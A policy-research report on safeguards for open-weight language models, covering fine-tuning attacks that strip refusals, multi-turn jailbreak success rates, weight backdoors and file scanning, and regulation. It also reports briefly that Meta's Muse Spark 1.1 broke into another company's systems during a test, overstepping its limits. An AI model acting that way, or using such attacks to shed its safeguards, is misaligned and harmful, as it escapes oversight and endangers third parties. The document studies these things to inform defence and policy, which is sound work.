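Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attack in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. That attack used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the model.

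Given such figures, a defence that multiplies the attacker's work by ten achieves little. Suppose that removing ordinary refusals takes 50 steps and costs $1, and that a resistant model takes 500 steps and costs $10. The extra $9 would deter hardly anyone. If one person pays it and 1,000 others download the altered model, that comes to less than a cent each.

Qi and colleagues sensibly argue that developers should state exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands and for how long. They compare safeguards with safes, which are rated by how long they resist a skilled burglar with common tools, such as 15 minutes. That delay is useful in a bank because an alarm may bring the police before the safe opens. But nobody is watching when someone retrains a downloaded model at home, so the same delay creates no chance to intervene.

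The defender also uses more compute than the attacker. By the rough count above, TAR took the equivalent of 61,000 ordinary updates and gave consistent protection for about 500 attack steps, or more than 120 updates per attack step. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15 times as much compute as the longest attack it withstood. A large developer easily has enough compute for either, but if attackers can always add another few hundred steps, a defender who relies on simulating longer and longer attacks will not keep up.

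A delay still helps in some situations. A casual user may give up after one or two failed attempts, especially if the model seems broken rather than protected. Retraining also requires suitable data as well as computing time, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how much of an obstacle the data requirement is. Harmful examples are easy to find for most kinds of everyday misuse, but detailed technical material on weapons is scarcer, which is another reason filtering may hold up better than the price of computing time suggests. The figure of tens of dollars applies to small models, and the same number of training steps is a more serious barrier for a model the size of Inkling because of the hardware required.

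Tamper resistance may be easier to justify as protection against accidents than against deliberate attacks. A company can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes the model on harmless data. Qi and colleagues count protection against this as real progress, even if a determined attacker could still get past the safeguards. An honest user does not repeat the training until a safeguard fails or search through hundreds of settings for the most harmful result, so the defence only has to survive ordinary fine-tuning. Filtering did so in the test by O'Brien and colleagues, but circuit breaking did not.

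## What developers, hosting sites and users do with released models

Most of the experiments so far used models that someone else had already released. They test what a protection can do, but not whether developers use it before publishing their own weights. Outsiders can learn that largely from what developers choose to report, and some report much more than others.

### What developers report

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the technology company Cisco, compares the documents released with eight open-weight models. The table combines this comparison with details from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's disclosures about Kimi K3.1 Pro.

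| Model | Safety work reported |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Filtered pretraining data, refusal training, jailbreak tests, tests under hostile fine-tuning |
| Gemma 3 (Google), Llama 3.3 (Meta), Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | Scores on safety benchmarks |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Removal of hacking material from training |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba), DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Large 2 | None in their technical reports |

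No entry mentions differential privacy or a search for backdoors. DeepSeek and Mistral have released newer models, including Mistral Large 4, so the last row may not describe what they do now.

A developer may also have done work that it did not report, and how likely this is depends on the protection. Differential privacy takes a great deal of compute and lowers scores, but it gives the developer something to advertise. A company that had pretrained a large model with it would almost certainly say so. VaultGemma, apparently still the largest open model pretrained this way, has 1 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion. Silence about differential privacy is therefore good evidence that the developer did not use it. (For Gemma 3 there is no need to guess, because Google compared VaultGemma with it as a model trained without differential privacy.)

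A developer that doesn't mention backdoor scans may still have run one, so its silence is much weaker evidence than silence about differential privacy. A scan takes little compute, leaves the model unchanged if it finds nothing, and could embarrass the developer if it finds something. Silence about adversarial training is somewhere in between, because a developer may include jailbreaks in its refusal training without calling it adversarial training.

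OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss has a section headed "Adversarial Training", but it describes how the company retrained the model to do harm, as an attacker might. To protect gpt-oss against hostile prompts, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then gave safe replies to 98% to 99% of prompts that contained known jailbreaks. Adversarial training differs from ordinary refusal training because developers search for new attacks against the model as training goes on, and OpenAI does not describe doing this.

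Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to try to limit what the model can do, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the cuts presumably affected only this later stage. An attacker who wants a stronger tool could use DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

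According to TechInformed, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3 and found that, even without tampering, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026. The announcement (Amazon, 2026) gives its scores for coding, science and professional work, along with its speed and price. In its safety framework, Amazon promises to test its frontier models with automated benchmarks and expert red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but this general promise doesn't show how Ergo performs on such tests.

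### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually test whether the released version refuses harmful requests, although a determined attacker will modify that version. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

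Retraining reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

Retraining did less to improve the model's abilities. In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of the company's tests and lower on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. In hacking, the improvement was within the margin of error, and no version completed a simulated network attack without hints.

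OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on comparisons with o3 and with open models that people could already download. Its safety framework has a "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this threshold and concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was too. It also found that releasing gpt-oss would add little beyond the existing open models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

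The same tests included a check on data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous text out of the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable closed model trained without that cut. This does not contradict the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, in which much more thorough filtering worked, because a model can still learn a lot from half of a large dataset.

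"Worst case" here means the worst that OpenAI managed to produce. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent.

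This approach doesn't rely on safeguards inside the weights. OpenAI released the model because it judged that the model would be acceptable even without its refusals. Checking this is sensible, given how poorly tamper-resistant models have done in independent tests, but it helps only while models stay below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models may eventually reach it, and that developers will then need new methods, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks. Independent testers have mostly overcome the existing methods of that kind.

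In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object to the comparison with existing models because each release raises the level against which developers judge the next one. Wallace and colleagues share this concern and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Özcan and colleagues also complain that OpenAI decided on its release without external oversight. The outside reviewers could advise the company but could not stop the release.

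Few other developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. In their longer study for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, they also note that Meta published Llama 4 earlier in 2025 with no public assessment against the company's own safety framework.

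### Copies without refusals

Users soon removed the refusals from gpt-oss and shared the results publicly, repeating part of what OpenAI had done in private. Özcan and colleagues counted hundreds of such copies of gpt-oss and thousands of advanced open models in general, which is consistent with Casper's estimate of about 7,000. Hugging Face hosts them openly, usually under labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated".

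The numbers show that many people can remove refusals and want to share the result, but they do not measure harm. Some people want a model that will write violent fiction or discuss security flaws without lecturing them. Companies also publish such models. The search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects censored in China and released the result. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a more worrying case, in which a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make a dangerous virus. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked.

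As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warn against treating this as proof of safety because the models' abilities are growing quickly. Altered copies of a weak model do little damage even if many people download them, but removing the refusals from a model that could really help a novice make a weapon would be far more serious.

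### Refusals that fail in conversation

Many attackers do not need an altered copy of a model. Chang and colleagues tested eight released models without changing the weights. They sent each model 1,024 hostile prompts as single messages, then had an automated attacker try to get a harmful answer over several messages. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
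|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Average | 13.1% | 64.2% |

Every model did 1.7 to 8.5 times worse in conversation than on single messages. Single-message scores also poorly predicted which models would hold up in conversation. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b tied for the best score on single messages, but Phi-4 failed considerably more often than gpt-oss-20b in conversation. Gemma rose from fifth place on single messages to first in conversation.

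A developer that publishes only single-message results can make a model look much safer than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-20b replied safely to 96% to 98% of prompts with known jailbreaks, close to Cisco's single-message figure. In the same model card, on a harder benchmark made up largely of longer conversations, the model replied safely to only 66% of requests about non-violent crime.

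Chang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much each company cares about safety. That may be partly right, but the models also differ greatly in size. Gemma 3 1B is by far the smallest, and a model may fail to give a harmful answer only because it can't follow a long conversation. A language model graded the replies and may have wrongly counted some attacks as successes. Cisco also sells the testing product used in the study and recommends buying such protection. None of this is likely to explain a fivefold difference in the average.

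Adversarial training might help here, but the experiments with R2D2, CAT and latent attacks mostly tested single requests. A method that does well on those could still fail in a longer conversation, as several of the models in the table did.

### Books inside the weights

Training text can also be recovered from released models. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel and *1984*. The models they tested had not memorised most other books. Access to the weights made memorisation much easier to measure, because the researchers could calculate how likely a model was to produce a passage instead of generating thousands of replies and waiting for it to appear.

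Differential privacy gives little protection to widely copied text, such as famous books. It is better suited to a private letter that appears once, but a study of well-known books would not detect that kind of text.

### What a file scan can find

A downloaded model's files can contain malicious code unrelated to what the model has learned. Many older models use Python's pickle format, which stores instructions that Python runs to rebuild saved objects when someone loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that, for example, steal passwords. A newer format, Safetensors, contains only numbers and a short description of them, so loading it runs no code from the file. Amazon's page for Ergo on Hugging Face carries the Safetensors label.

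The format does not remove every risk, because some models need extra Python code from the same page and the software that runs a model can have its own flaws. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* describes a flaw in Ray, a popular open-source framework for AI programs, that exposed thousands of companies in March 2024. Attackers could steal credentials, control servers and corrupt models.

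Hosting sites scan for such problems. According to Özcan and colleagues, Hugging Face works with Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI that had helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of open models by July 2025. Guardian looks for code that attacks the computer when the model runs, and for architectural backdoors, which are extra steps in the model's program. One such step might check each input for a trigger and change the answer when it finds one. A scanner has a good chance of detecting these steps because ordinary models don't have them.

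A backdoor in the weights is much harder to detect than malicious code. An attacker who plants one by fine-tuning changes only the values of the weights. The attacker can save the result as a Safetensors file, which will pass a file scan because it contains no malicious code.

A hosting site looking for such a backdoor would have to run the model, as Microsoft's backdoor scanner does. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. If a scan averaged one GPU-hour at $3, checking them all would cost about $600,000, which a large company could afford. The greater difficulty is that scans for fixed trigger phrases can miss backdoors that respond to a topic or a writing style, and users might well read a "scanned" label as a promise that the model is safe.

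R Street suggests that hosting sites attach a cryptographic record of who changed a model and when. This would help users distinguish the file the developer published from an altered copy. It would not help if the developer had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, which users usually cannot check for themselves. For example, according to NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3, Moonshot's model card does not disclose the pretraining datasets or how the company collected them.

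### Who wants built-in protections

The Centre for Future Generations wants developers to build safeguards into the model itself. In a study for the centre, Özcan and colleagues describe TAR and machine unlearning, which tries to erase selected knowledge from a trained model, as promising but immature. They propose tiers of release rather than asking governments to require any one technique. Most models would remain open to everyone. Those above a set risk threshold would go only to approved researchers, much as patient data from medical databases such as the UK Biobank does, or would run in a controlled environment where researchers can use them without getting the weights. This would give up open release for the most dangerous models, which is probably more reliable than built-in safeguards, given how TAR has done in later tests.

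Chang and colleagues also urge developers to make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute has mainly contributed research and testing, including its work on the filtering study and its evaluation of Kimi K3.

The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited regulation, prefers voluntary guidelines adapted to how a model will be used. These might include a checklist of tests before release, but no formal approval process. The institute also wants to protect developers of lower-risk models from liability when others misuse them, and to use public money to support shared tools for checking models. It cites a 2024 review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which found too little evidence to justify broad restrictions on open weights.

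R Street's main example of bad regulation is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for certain harms. Opponents argued that it was vague, hard to enforce and especially burdensome for smaller developers, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the objection about smaller developers is weaker against it than against a rule that covers every open-weight release.

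OpenAI's tests give an idea of how expensive such a rule could be to follow. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 GPUs, or about $6.3 million at $3 an hour. The tests assumed an attacker with a budget of at least $1 million, roughly a sixth of that. For a model that cost $200,000 to train, the same budget would be five times the training cost. A smaller model would take less compute to attack, but the developer would still need specialist data, expert graders and outside reviewers, which do not get much cheaper as models shrink. A small company could more easily run a shared set of tests that someone else maintains, which is close to what R Street proposes.

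### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the technical documentation that the Act requires for closed models. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

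The rule of thumb used earlier puts Inkling's training compute at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the limit, and Qwen3-8B's at 1.7 × 10²⁴, well below it. For a model as close to the limit as Inkling, a small difference in how the developer counts compute could decide which duties apply.

The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which means attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Adversarial training is a different practice, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require it. They also do not require differential privacy or backdoor removal.

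A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. For models with systemic risk, it calls for safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. This standard is hard for open-weight models to meet, because no safeguard tested so far reliably withstands a determined attacker who retrains the model. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor an open model after release. It therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model. Mistral had reportedly committed to the code by July 2025.

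The US federal government set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models in 2026. Few details are public, but as of August it apparently did not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks the exemption makes little sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, for example, broke into another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, which could cause the same kind of accident whether or not its weights are public.

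Critics of reviewing open models usually object that attackers can remove any safeguards the reviewers approve. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning can also remove closed models' safeguards. This is true but understates the difference, because a company that controls a closed model can refuse the fine-tuning job or close the account. His example of Meta is more convincing, because accidents happen to people who use a model without modifying it, and a safeguard still works for them even if someone else could remove it.

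MacCarthy would also ban models that fail the review. Critics answer that copies spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would only affect people who obey the law. MacCarthy points out that most people get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. A ban enforced through these companies would keep a dangerous model away from most businesses and casual users, but it would do much less to stop a well-funded group that had its own hardware and had downloaded the weights before the ban.
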